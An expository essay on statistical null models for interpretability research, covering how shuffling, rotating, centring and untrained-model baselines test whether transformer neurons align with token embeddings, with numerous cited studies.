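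Weights inside the bulk can still matter. Dewage and colleagues removed the spikes from Mistral-7B's attention matrices, and the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 63% to 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. But when they removed an equal number of components from the bulk of LLaMA-2-7B, its score also fell, from 46% to 33%. A matrix that resembles its shuffled version can therefore contain learned information that can't be detected from its eigenvalues.

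Spikes are also weak evidence about neurons and tokens. Suppose a layer has 3,072 neurons and 768 coordinates, and one coordinate holds 10% of the squared weight. That coordinate alone produces an eigenvalue of at least 76.8σ², far above the edge of the bulk at 2.25σ². This spike doesn't require a match between a particular neuron and a particular token. Replacing the neurons with suitable mixtures of one another would also leave the eigenvalues unchanged, so they can't show that individual neurons are special.

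### Shuffled pruning masks

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, used shuffling to test methods that remove weights before training. Each method produces a mask, a list of which weights to keep, using its own criterion, such as each weight's estimated effect on the model's error. Frankle and colleagues shuffled the mask within each layer, which changes which weights are removed but not how many, and then trained the network.

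Accuracy stayed the same or improved for all four methods. So the useful information in the masks was how much to prune each layer, not which weights to prune. The same shuffle lowered accuracy when the mask came from removing the smallest weights after training, which shows that the test can detect a mask whose individual choices matter. The experiments used image classifiers, so they don't show how language models would behave.

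*Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?* (Singh and Liu, 2021) offers an explanation for the first result, finding that shuffling barely changed the distribution of the remaining weights in each layer.

At extreme levels of pruning, shuffling made one method, SynFlow, more accurate in two of the networks. SynFlow tends to remove whole neurons. At more moderate levels, it removed 31% of them in one network, and shuffling reduced this to 1%. The shuffle had destroyed this harmful pattern along with the method's choices of which individual weights to remove. Shuffling weights usually destroys several features at once, so a difference between real and shuffled weights can have several causes.

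### Which claims each shuffle can support

| Shuffle | What a low p-value supports | What the test can inflate |
|---|---|---|
| Within each neuron | The neuron's large weights are in particular coordinates | Claims about individual tokens, if neurons and tokens share outlier coordinates |
| Across neurons | The combination of values within neurons matters | Claims about individual tokens, if many neurons share a combination of coordinates |
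| Whole matrix | The layer's weights are not arranged at random | The same claims as shuffling within neurons, and claims based on dot products if neurons differ in length |
| Relabelling | Neurons are matched with something outside the shuffled matrix, such as their input weights | Claims about individual pairs, if groups of similar neurons are matched only as groups |

Shuffling within neurons and shuffling across them are more informative together than either is alone. Suppose 300 neurons in a layer exceed some cutoff, compared with an average of 5 after shuffling within neurons and 280 after shuffling across them. The distribution of values in each coordinate accounts for most of the excess, leaving only about 20 neurons to explain. If shuffling across neurons also gives about 5, the combinations of values matter, but the cause could still be a direction that many neurons share. Shuffling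 within neurons while leaving known outlier coordinates in place tests whether the remaining coordinates contribute to the match.

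## What does rotating the weights or the neuron basis test?

The result of a shuffle depends on the coordinates in which a model stores its weights. Suppose all neurons in a gated layer have large values in one outlier coordinate, some positive and some negative. Shuffling each coordinate's values across neurons keeps the large values in that coordinate. But if the whole model is first rotated in a way that changes its weights and not the function it computes, the outlier spreads over all coordinates, and the same shuffle no longer preserves it. A null model that uses rotations instead of shuffles avoids this problem because rotations preserve lengths and angles in any coordinates.

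Three different operations are called rotation. Let W be a matrix with one row per neuron and U a matrix with one row per token, with every row scaled to length 1, so that WUᵀ contains the cosine between each neuron and each token. Let Q be a random rotation of the d-dimensional residual stream, and let R be a random rotation that replaces each neuron with a weighted sum of all the neurons in its layer.

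| Operation | WUᵀ becomes | What it keeps | What it can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate the whole stream | (WQ)(UQ)ᵀ = WUᵀ | Every cosine | Whether single coordinates are special |
| Rotate only the neurons | WQUᵀ | Angles between neurons, and angles between tokens | Whether the neurons are related to the token vectors at all |
| Mix the neurons | RWUᵀ | The layer's total squared weight in every direction | Whether individual neurons are special directions |

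### Rotating the whole residual stream

In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) prove that one can rotate the entire residual stream of a model with RMSNorm without changing the model's output. The embeddings enter the stream rotated, and every matrix that writes to the stream adds a rotated vector. RMSNorm only divides a vector by its size, which a rotation doesn't change. Every matrix that reads from the stream undoes the rotation.

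The normalisation gains must first be folded into the reading matrices, because with a separate gain for each coordinate, the rotation would change the model's function. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, so Ashkboos and colleagues build that subtraction into the writing matrices and convert the model to RMSNorm. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that the rotation still changes the function in models that normalise a layer's output before adding it to the stream, because the gains there come after the writing matrix.

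This rotation is useless as a null model for alignment with tokens because it leaves every cosine unchanged, so the p-value is always 1, as it is for relabelling neurons. It is useful for statistics that depend on single coordinates. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) reports that rotating a trained model with 200 million parameters changed its loss only a tiny amount. Before rotation, a typical layer had outliers in 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates, and the activations had very heavy tails. In a randomly rotated basis, the kurtosis of the activations was almost exactly 3, the value for a Gaussian.

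Outlier coordinates are therefore not necessary for the model's computation. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah provisionally attribute them to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which scales each weight's update separately and so treats the stored coordinates differently from other directions. Later experiments support this explanation, since models trained with an optimiser that keeps Adam's running averages in a rotated basis did not have the outliers.

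### Rotating only the neurons

Rotating the neurons but not the token vectors turns each neuron into a random direction. For a single neuron, this is equivalent to the isotropic null and has the same thresholds.

For a whole layer, the rotation is a better null model than independent random directions because it keeps similar neurons similar. This matters for counts such as the 600 neurons of a Llama layer in the earlier example, where chance would produce 410. The excess is more than nine standard deviations if the neurons are independent, but only about three if they come in groups of ten near-copies, because each group then passes or fails together and the standard deviation rises from 20 to about 62. Such grouping is an extreme case, since Gurnee and colleagues found very few neurons with nearly identical weights in the GPT-2 and Pythia models they studied.

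The rotation does not help against anisotropy. Suppose the direction of the mean embedding holds 25% of each token vector's squared length and 4% of a neuron's. The component along this direction is √0.25 = 0.5 for the tokens and √0.04 = 0.2 for the neuron. If the signs agree, the neuron's cosine with every token rises by

0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10.

At d = 2,048, that is 4.5 standard deviations of the cosine with a random direction, although the neuron doesn't single out any token. With the vocabulary of Llama-3.2-1B and otherwise random vectors, the average cosine with the nearest token would be:

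| | Original token vectors | Centred token vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron with the 4% lean | 0.183 | 0.096 |
| The same neuron, randomly rotated | 0.085 | 0.098 |

Nearly every neuron with this lean would exceed 0.153, the 5% threshold for a search of all neurons and tokens in the model. Centring removes the difference.

### How strongly real embeddings lean

A share of 25% is realistic for GPT-2 small. Luisto's mean cosine of 0.27 between pairs of the model's token embeddings implies that the mean direction holds about 27% of their squared length. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, by Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), reports an average cosine of 0.518 between the unembedding vectors and their mean, which gives the same share (0.518² ≈ 0.27). They centre the vectors before projecting them onto attention heads.

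Dot products between token embeddings can be misleading when all the embeddings share a large constant offset. In GPT-2, when one takes the dot product of a token's embedding with every token's embedding, the largest is nearly always with the token itself. In GPT-Neo, the largest is always with the token that has the longest vector, whichever token one starts from, because its embeddings share such an offset. Subtracting the mean embedding makes them look normal.

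Anisotropy varies greatly between models. *Kronecker Embeddings* compares six recent models and finds about 60 times as much anisotropy in GPT-OSS-120B as in the next most anisotropic one. Higher uncentred cosines in one model than in another may therefore reflect only a difference in anisotropy.

Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, describe output embeddings as nearly isotropic around a centre that has moved away from zero. They attribute the shift to Adam, as Elhage, Lasenby and Olah do the outlier coordinates. In training runs prone to instability, the final residual stream state also had a consistent component along the mean embedding. Output weights might share this component for reasons unrelated to individual tokens.

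### Centring, whitening and sign flips

Centring removes the component that all tokens share, but the embeddings still vary more in some directions than in others. For example, the direction of greatest variation may separate common words from rare ones. Principal component analysis finds these directions. The first component is the direction in which the centred embeddings vary most, and each later component is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. *Kronecker Embeddings* describes a method from 2018 that removes the mean and the top few components, on the grounds that they encode word frequency instead of meaning.

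Whitening rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally along every component. To keep the dot products unchanged, one applies the opposite rescaling to the neurons. The cosine between a neuron w and a token u then becomes

(w · u − w · μ) / (s ℓ),

where μ is the mean embedding, s is the standard deviation of the neuron's dot products over all tokens, and ℓ is the length of the whitened token vector, typically about √d. Apart from ℓ, this is the number of standard deviations by which the token's score differs from the neuron's average score. If all the whitened token vectors have the same length, the average squared cosine is 1/d for every neuron, real or random. Real neurons can then differ from random ones only in how the cosines are distributed, for instance in whether a few tokens stand far apart from the rest.

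A third method changes the null model instead of the data. One writes the neuron in terms of the principal components of the centred embeddings, with coordinates a₁, …, a_d, and gives each coordinate a random sign. This keeps the neuron's squared length in every component but destroys the combination of signs that would make it point towards a particular token. If the token has coordinates b₁, …, b_d and both vectors have length 1, their cosine over many random flips has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of

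√(a₁²b₁² + a₂²b₂² + … + a_d²b_d²).

If the neuron spreads its squared length evenly over all components, this equals 1/√d, as it does for random directions. If the neuron and the tokens share large components, it can be much higher.

Suppose one component holds 20% of the squared length of both a neuron and every centred token vector, and is positive for half of the tokens and negative for the rest. At d = 2,048, the neuron's cosine with its nearest token would be about 0.28 on average. A full random rotation would give about 0.09, so the neuron's alignment would look highly significant. Random sign flips would still give about 0.28, because reversing the large component brings the neuron closer to the other half of the tokens.

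Flipping the same signs for every neuron in a layer also keeps the angles between neurons, so it is a restricted version of rotating only the neurons. An intermediate option is to rotate the neurons randomly within groups of components that have similar variances, because components with nearly equal variances are poorly determined. One should centre the embeddings before flipping signs. Otherwise half of the flips would reverse a neuron's lean towards all tokens, and the original neuron would look well aligned by comparison.

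Time series researchers use a similar method called surrogate data. To test whether a recording contains more than linear correlations, they split it into waves of different frequencies, keep the strength of each wave, and randomise its phase, which determines where its peaks fall. They then add the waves back together to get an artificial series with the same linear correlations over time but no other pattern. The neuron test uses components instead of frequencies and randomises signs instead of phases.

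The time-series method adds many waves with random phases, which gives roughly Gaussian values. If the original values are not Gaussian, the test may reject for that reason alone, so researchers often adjust the surrogates to match the original distribution. Sign flips have a similar problem because they break up outlier coordinates and tend to thin the tails of a neuron's weights.

### When stricter null models remove real signal

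Centring the unembeddings doesn't change the model's predictions, but centring the input embeddings can remove something the model uses. If a first-layer neuron's input weights point along the mean embedding, every token gives it a similar input, which works much like a change in its bias. This affects when the neuron fires, but it isn't evidence that the neuron aligns with a particular token.

The risk is greater for whitening and sign flips. Gurnee and colleagues show a neuron in GPT2-medium that raises the scores of tokens beginning with a space and lowers the scores of the others. If this distinction were one of the main components of the embeddings, most of the neuron's squared length could lie in that component. Each sign flip would then either keep the neuron's function or reverse it, so the neuron would never be significant in a test based on absolute cosines, which is another case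 of the Narcissus effect from ecology. Whitening would shrink the same component and magnify directions in which the embeddings barely vary, which may be mostly noise.

The unequal spread of embeddings also contains learned structure. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, computed the cosines between 20,000 token embeddings in each of several models and correlated them across models. The correlation was 0.81 between GPT-2 small and medium and 0.94 between the Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. A lean shared equally by all embeddings doesn't explain these correlations, because adding a constant to every cosine can't produce them. In GPT2-medium, the nearest neighbours of "police" include "cops" and "Officers". A null model that preserves the spread of the embeddings along such directions can still test whether a neuron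 distinguishes "police" from its neighbours, but it may hide the neuron's alignment with the whole group.

### Mixing the neurons of a layer

Mixing leaves the token vectors alone and replaces each neuron with a random weighted sum of all the neurons in the layer. If R is a rotation, the layer's total squared dot product with any token u stays the same:

(w₁ · u)² + (w₂ · u)² + … + (w_n · u)².

Rotating the neuron basis preserves the sum of the neurons' squared dot products with a token embedding and changes only how that sum is distributed over the neurons. Suppose four neurons have dot products of 0.8, 0, 0 and 0 with "cat". Mixing them evenly gives four neurons with dot products of 0.4 or −0.4, and the squares add up to 0.64 in both cases. If the 0.8 were instead spread over a layer of 3,072 neurons, the typical dot product would have a size of only 0.8/√3,072 ≈ 0.014. A statistic such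 as the highest cosine can therefore show whether single neurons are special, but the average squared dot product cannot, because rotation does not change it.

Mixing also keeps the subspace that the layer's neurons span. This is a weak constraint in most transformers, because the neurons can span the whole space, as 3,072 neurons can in 768 dimensions. The more important constraint is that mixing keeps the layer's total squared weight the same in each direction, including the direction of the mean embedding.

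But mixing distributes that weight unevenly. If every neuron has a component of 0.2 along the mean embedding, the mixtures have components that vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.2, and about 5% of them lie beyond 0.4 in either direction. With uncentred embeddings, some mixtures will therefore lie closer to their nearest token than any real neuron does, and the test may miss real alignment. Centring the embeddings solves this too. Researchers should also scale the neurons to equal length before mixing, or the longest ones will dominate the mixtures.

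Unlike rotating the whole stream, mixing neurons changes what the model computes, because the activation function acts on each neuron separately. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) uses the term "privileged basis" for axes that the architecture singles out in this way. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which transformations a later layer can undo. For ReLU, an activation function that sets negative values to zero, a later layer can undo only reordering the neurons and multiplying each by a positive number. When they applied either these transformations or random rotations to small image classifiers and retrained the later layers, the rotations reduced accuracy much more. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) also reports that retraining could not undo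 a random rotation.

These results show that a network needs its neurons in their own basis to compute correctly, but not that the neurons correspond to tokens or to anything else a person would recognise.

### Neurons that recur across GPT-2 models

The best-known use of mixing in language models is the 2024 comparison of neurons across GPT2-medium models by Gurnee and colleagues. They ran five models with different random seeds on 100 million tokens of varied text, and compared each neuron of one model with the neurons of the other four and with mixtures of them. To make the mixtures, they multiplied the activations of each layer by a random matrix, which is approximately a rotation. A neuron's excess correlation is the average over the four models of

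(highest correlation with a neuron) − (highest correlation with a mixture).

Both searches choose from equally many candidates, so the baseline accounts for the size of the search.

About 1.3% of the model's neurons (1,253 of 98,304) have an excess correlation above 0.5. Gurnee and colleagues call these neurons universal, though they say no principled threshold exists. The share was similar in Pythia-160M (1.26%) but higher in GPT2-small (4.16%). The most common type fires on one particular word or part of a word and occurs mainly in the first two layers. In the later layers, almost all universal neurons raise or lower the scores of some set of tokens.

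This is evidence that a small minority of neurons are special directions, and that many of these relate to tokens. But the 1.3% does not estimate how many neurons align with a token embedding, because the correlations compare activations. A neuron can recur in every model because it responds to a position in the text or to a topic, and a neuron that closely matches one token in its own model may have no counterpart in the others.

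### Does mixing also remove sparsity?

Many neurons are sparse, meaning they are inactive on most tokens and fire strongly on a few. A mixture of thousands of neurons is active almost all the time. If the neurons are independent and vary equally, an even mixture of n of them has 1/n of their average excess kurtosis. Neurons with an excess kurtosis of 400 would give a mixture of 4,096 neurons an excess kurtosis of about 0.1, close to the Gaussian value of 0. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah found the same loss of heavy tails when they rotated activations in the residual stream.

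So a mixture is a poor match for a sparse neuron even if the mixture includes an exact copy of that neuron. Under the same assumptions, the correlation between a neuron and an even mixture of k neurons that includes its copy is 1/√k, which is 0.71 for two neurons, 0.5 for four, and 0.016 for 4,096. In Gurnee and colleagues' data, the universal neurons were the sparse ones. They usually had a large negative bias, fired rarely, and had heavy-tailed inputs, while the inputs of other neurons were close to Gaussian.

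Whether removing sparsity makes the baseline unfair depends on the claim. If the claim is that neurons differ from other directions in their layer, the null model should remove sparsity, because it is one of those differences. A null model for the claim that two models have learned the same concept should keep sparsity and remove only the match. One way to do this is to shift one neuron's activations by several thousand tokens relative to the other's, which preserves how often and how strongly it fires but changes when. Another is to mix neurons only in pairs, which preserves much of the sparsity. A large drop in correlation after mixing only pairs would be better evidence that the match depends on individual neurons than a drop after mixing all 4,096.

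A mixture of many weight vectors usually has a vocabulary projection with thinner tails than that of a neuron that strongly promotes a few tokens. If such neurons are more common in a real layer than among mixtures of its weight vectors, then token information is concentrated in individual neurons, but this doesn't explain why training concentrated it there.

### Random directions in vision models

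Studies of image classifiers have reached opposite conclusions about whether neurons are special. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, compared the images that most strongly activated single neurons with those that scored highest along random directions, each a mixture of the same neurons. For both handwritten digits and photographs, the images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as those for a neuron. They concluded that the meaning lies in the space as a whole and not in individual neurons.

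Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, reached the opposite conclusion with a stricter measure. They used images in which people had marked the location of objects, parts, textures and other concepts. For each of the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, they took the image regions with the strongest 0.5% of its activations. They then computed how well these regions matched the regions marked for each concept:

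(area in both) / (area in either).

A neuron counted as a detector of its best concept if this ratio was above 0.04. After a random rotation of the 256 neurons, the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops. The rotated layer contained the same information, since a later layer could rotate it back.

The two studies used much the same null model but different statistics. Szegedy and colleagues judged by eye whether a few top images had something in common. The top images for almost any direction do, so almost any direction passes this test. Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators likewise found patterns about as often for random directions as for coordinates of BERT. Bau and colleagues asked whether a direction matches one predefined concept throughout a large set of images. Their count includes each concept only once, so part of the drop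 could come from several rotated neurons detecting the same concept.

Godfrey and colleagues repeated the rotation in newer networks and found that the result depends on the activation function. In a standard ResNet-50, the number of interpretable neurons fell as before. When they removed the ReLU from the outputs they were testing, the number stayed about the same. In ConvNeXt, which has no activation function at that point either, the number rose. Both networks without the activation function had far fewer interpretable neurons before rotation, so there was less room for a drop.

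The choice of baseline also affects whether we conclude that separately trained image classifiers develop the same neurons. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) reports that their neuron axes match better than rotated axes do. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* reports that neurons match less well between two trained networks than between two untrained networks, except in the narrowest networks. These findings are compatible, since training could make networks less alike overall while leaving their neurons more alike than random mixtures of neurons.

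Godfrey and colleagues' reasoning implies that a transformer's MLP neurons should be special, because an activation function acts on each of them, and that the coordinates of the residual stream should not be. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested the residual stream in 12 language models. They matched each coordinate of one model with its most correlated coordinate in another and measured the correlation on new sentences. The average was 0.27 for the original coordinates and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference was small, but the original coordinates scored higher in all 12 comparisons. An optimised rotation gave much higher correlations than either, so most of what the models share lies in directions other than their coordinates.

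## What does comparison with an untrained model test?

Shuffles and rotations rearrange weights that training has already produced. Researchers can instead take weights from a model that was never trained, or from one trained on different data. Comparing against these models can show whether training produced a match between neurons and tokens, and which part of the training was responsible. The table lists five such null models, roughly from easiest to hardest to beat.

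| Null model | What it keeps | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh initialisation | The architecture and the distribution of starting weights | Everything learned |
| Step-0 checkpoint of the same run | Also the starting weights of each particular neuron and token | Everything learned |
| Trained embeddings with reinitialised layers | What training did to the token vectors | Everything learned in the layers |
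| Neurons from one run, embeddings from another | What each run learned on its own | The joint development of neurons and tokens |
| Model trained on scrambled text | The training procedure and word frequencies | Word order and whatever depends on it |

### Random weights and random directions

A new model's weights are usually drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero. A vector of such weights is equally likely to point in any direction, so untrained neurons and token vectors are both random directions. In GPT-2 small, an untrained neuron's cosine with its nearest untrained token vector averages 0.152, while a random direction's cosine with its nearest trained token vector averages about 0.13. The untrained model gives a slightly higher baseline only because its token vectors are spread more evenly. Neither baseline controls for a direction that trained neurons and trained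 token vectors both tend toward.

Keeping the trained embeddings and reinitialising the layers doesn't solve this. For a statistic computed from weights, that null model is the isotropic null.

Comparison with an untrained model can mislead if the statistic is a dot product. GPT-2's token vectors start with entries whose standard deviation is 0.02, so their initial length is about 0.02 × √768 ≈ 0.55. After training, their average length is 3.96, about seven times greater. This alone would make dot products about seven times larger, even if no vector had changed direction.

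The step-0 checkpoint contains the weights that a particular run started from. It is a single draw, so a count for one layer can't give a p-value below 1/2. But every trained neuron has a counterpart in it, so one can take each trained neuron's nearest token and check how that token ranked for the same neuron at step 0. If the starting weights had no influence, the average rank would be halfway down the list, with a standard error of about 0.45 percentage points for 4,096 independent neurons. A clearly better average would mean that chance resemblances at the start helped determine which token each neuron ended up with.

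### Activations without training

Untrained models are much more useful as a baseline for activations, because even random layers give activations some structure. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) derives that the outputs of a random first MLP layer with ReLU have an expected cosine of 1/π ≈ 0.32 for two unrelated inputs. The reason is that ReLU never gives negative values. For a standard normal input, its output averages 1/√(2π) and the square of its output averages 1/2, so the expected cosine for two independent inputs is

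(1/2π) / (1/2) = 1/π.

Some measures are high in untrained models for this kind of reason. *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) measures how closely two subspaces of a model's internal states match, with a maximum score of 1. With noise as input, four trained models scored between 0.75 and 0.99, and the same models with random weights scored between 0.62 and 0.74. The paper concludes that the trained weights inflate the measure. In one model, however, the score was only 0.08 higher with trained weights than with random ones.

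*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies such baselines to probes, which are simple models that predict some property from activations. In the first experiment, linear probes used the average activations in each layer of BERT to tell positive from negative film reviews in a set of 1,000 sentences. Probes on every layer did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The random models probably do well because each word still has its own random vector. A sentence's average then reveals which words it contains, and a probe can learn to associate "awful" with negative reviews. BERT may still represent sentiment, since fitting 768 weights to 900 training sentences is noisy and its advantage over the random models did grow in later layers.

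For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the random models, and their margin is much smaller than their margin over guessing the most common tag. Many words almost always belong to one part of speech, so a probe needs little more than the word's identity to predict the tag.

The third experiment kept the trained embeddings of Pythia-160m and randomised only its layers. Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The raw embeddings explained about 45% of the variance, and the output of the random layers explained about 38%. The trained final layers beat the random ones by about 25 standard deviations, which the paper takes as confirmation that the model learns to encode space beyond what its embeddings contain. But a model that passed its embeddings on unchanged would explain about 45% of the variance, so it would also beat the random layers. The trained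 layers must also beat the raw embeddings to show that they add information.

*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) also attributes above-chance scores in untrained models to the similarity of input embeddings. It searched the raw coordinates of three models for interpretable features. The trained models averaged 0.76 to 0.84 and the untrained ones 0.60 to 0.68, where 0.5 is expected by chance. Of 175 candidate features, 11 reached the cutoff of 0.75 in the untrained version of Mistral 7B, and none did in the untrained versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B.

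### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, to autoencoders trained on randomised versions of those models. For 100 features per autoencoder, a language model described what the feature responds to, then used that description to judge which tokens activate it. At the largest model size, the descriptions worked about as well for the randomised models as for the trained one, but the gap was wider at smaller sizes.

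Scores were near chance only in a control where every occurrence of a token got a new random embedding. The descriptions therefore seem to work as long as each token keeps the same vector, whether or not the layers have learned anything.

The number of different tokens that activate a feature did differ between the trained and random models. In the trained models, features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, while in the random models they mostly kept responding to one or a few. A unit that fires on a single token is therefore weak evidence of learning, because random layers produce such units too.

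Heap and colleagues also compared two kinds of random weights: the step-0 checkpoint, and noise with the same mean and variance as each trained matrix. The noise gave results closer to the trained model's. They suggest this is because training changes the size of the weights. Matching the variance is the better choice if the claim isn't about weight size.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also reports high scores for a random GPT-2, but its features did not recur when the researchers retrained the autoencoder with another seed. The paper recommends also testing whether features are stable across seeds.

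In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model but randomised part of the autoencoder. These baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for targeted edits of the model's behaviour, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for ordinary autoencoders. However, one version that did especially well was only partly random, because each feature's direction could move during training as long as its cosine with its random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above. Such a vector can still have a cosine of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 with a learned direction, far more than chance produces in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B.

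Other statistics separate learned from random features more clearly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, reports a wider gap when a probe can use five features instead of one, and says that autoencoders with frozen random directions are much worse at controlling a known circuit in a language model. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) compared learned features with a random dictionary of the same width. On three biomedical matching tasks, the learned features scored 0.10 to 0.13 higher on a ranking measure with a maximum of 1. The two dictionaries had about the same average number of active features, but 11% of the random features never fired in a calibration sample, which may explain part of the gap.

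### Can the randomisation test itself mislead?

Testing with random weights became popular, and controversial, in research on saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that mattered most to an image classifier. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's weights with random ones, block by block from the output downwards, and compared the maps before and after. A method fails this test if its maps hardly change, because such maps can't depend on what the network learned.

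Plain gradients and GradCAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which ignores negative gradients, failed, and its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. For some other methods, the result depended on the statistic. The maps from integrated gradients still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks were randomized, and their absolute values still correlated with those of the original maps. With signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

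Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images could explain such failures. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so a correct map highlights the digit, and a random network's map may well highlight it too. So they built tasks in which the most visible object isn't always the right answer. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso with the trained network but both objects with a random network, so it passed the test. They accept that an explanation must depend on the model, but they doubt that the test can distinguish good methods from bad ones, because both methods they tested now passed.

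*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticises randomising the layers from the output down. The lower layers then stay trained for most of the test, and their strongest activations can continue to dominate the maps. The maps may therefore change only a little, even if the method depends on the model.

The objection about images also applies to language models. If a trained and a random model score the same, the statistic may be insensitive to learning, or the correct answer may be available without learning. A task that can't be solved from the token alone would help distinguish these two explanations. For example, a neuron has to use the context to distinguish a river bank from a savings bank.

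### Neurons from one run, embeddings from another

A trained neuron differs from a random one in many ways unrelated to tokens. One can keep those differences in the baseline by comparing a trained model's neurons with the embeddings of a second model that differs only in its random seed.

But the two models don't use the same coordinates. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared nine Pythia-70m models and found that their residual streams differ by what looks like a uniformly random rotation. The distance between such a rotation and no rotation should be about √(2d), which is 32 for d = 512, and the measured value agreed to within 0.1%. De Varda and colleagues found slightly more agreement between the original coordinates of different models than between rotated ones, so the rotation may not be perfectly random. Still, comparing one model's neurons with another's tokens is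 mostly equivalent to rotating only the neurons, but takes more compute. Like that rotation, it doesn't control for a shared lean.

McCann also undoes the rotation by running both models on the same text and computing the rotation that brings their activations closest together. Before this step, a sparse autoencoder trained on one model reconstructed the other's activations worse than a constant average would. Afterwards, it reconstructed them almost as well as those of the model it was trained on.

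With the rotation undone, however, the comparison may no longer be a null model. If both runs developed a neuron for "police", the first model's neuron would also lie close to the second model's embedding of "police". The baseline would then contain the effect under test, as in the Narcissus effect. This comparison is better for checking whether a match replicates. A compromise would be to align only the mean embeddings and the few largest principal components, and rotate all other directions at random. This would keep most of the lean but destroy most matches with individual tokens.

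Additional seeds are useful even without mixing models. *Context Staircase* (2026) reports that changing only the seed can visibly change the arrangement of the embeddings in models that start from small weights. Counting the close neurons in several complete runs shows how much the count varies between runs, which no null model for a single run can show.

### Networks trained on other problems

In *PHYSSAE*, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) tested whether the hidden layers of small networks that learn to solve equations from physics represent quantities such as the slope or curvature of the solution. For comparison, they used both untrained networks and networks trained on other problems.

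They rejected the obvious permutation test, which scatters a quantity's values over random points in space and time. Scattering removes the smoothness that the real quantities share with nearly everything such a network computes, so every quantity passed the test by more than five standard deviations.

For each of the first six equations, the comparison set was 5 untrained networks and 15 networks trained on the other equations. A result counted if it exceeded the 95th percentile of these 20 networks' scores. A result can still count when one of the 20 scores higher than the real network, so the p-value can be as high as 2/21 ≈ 0.095.

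Their strongest evidence comes from predictions that they recorded before training networks on three new equations. Of the 24 results they predicted, 23 held. One of the equations was a version of Burgers' equation, which describes how shock waves form in a fluid. A linear probe recovered its diffusion term with an R² of 0.99, against 0.15 for the null networks. The probe recovered the advection term equally well, but there the null networks reached 0.56. The same R² is therefore much better evidence of learning for the diffusion term than for the advection term.

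Beating the null networks shows that training on the equation left a specific trace, but not that the network learned the correct solution. Among the earlier equations, the network for fast convection failed to solve its equation, with an error of 98%, and still beat the null for all four of its quantities. The network for the heat equation solved it with an error of 0.1%, yet none of its three quantities beat the null with single features, because any network can represent such smooth functions.

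### Training on scrambled text

A model trained on scrambled text develops many of the ordinary effects of training, such as longer weight vectors. Like the neutral models of ecology, it simulates a process instead of rearranging the result. What it tests depends on the kind of scrambling:

- Shuffling all the tokens in the corpus keeps only their frequencies. The best prediction is then the same in every context. If neurons still align with tokens as often as in the real model, frequencies and the training algorithm are enough to explain it.
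- Shuffling the words within each document also keeps information about which words occur together. "Police" and "officer" could still end up with similar vectors.
- Replacing each word with its own made-up word keeps everything except the spelling. A neuron that would have aligned with "cat" would align with its replacement, so this can't test alignment, just as relabelling the neurons can't.

Parra (2026), in *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, ran experiments of this kind, but measured how well a model's activations predict people's brain activity while they read. Parra trained 25 models with the GPT-2 small architecture on simple English stories or on computer code, all with the same tokenizer. On one benchmark, the average correlation was 0.122 for the models trained on stories, 0.069 for those trained on code and 0.064 for random weights. The code models' positive score is therefore only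 slightly higher than an untrained model's.

In further runs, Parra shuffled the word order of the stories or swapped words for others of the same part of speech. Neither change made a detectable difference, and even doing both lowered the score only slightly. Each condition had only three seeds, so small effects could have gone unnoticed. But the result suggests that scrambled text can retain much of what the researcher means to remove.

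Memorisation is another risk. Adebayo and colleagues also trained image classifiers on randomly permuted labels, and the classifiers reached more than 95% accuracy on their training images by memorising the labels. A language model that sees a small scrambled corpus many times could also memorise it, and this might make its neurons align with tokens. Using a corpus large enough that the model sees each part only once avoids this.

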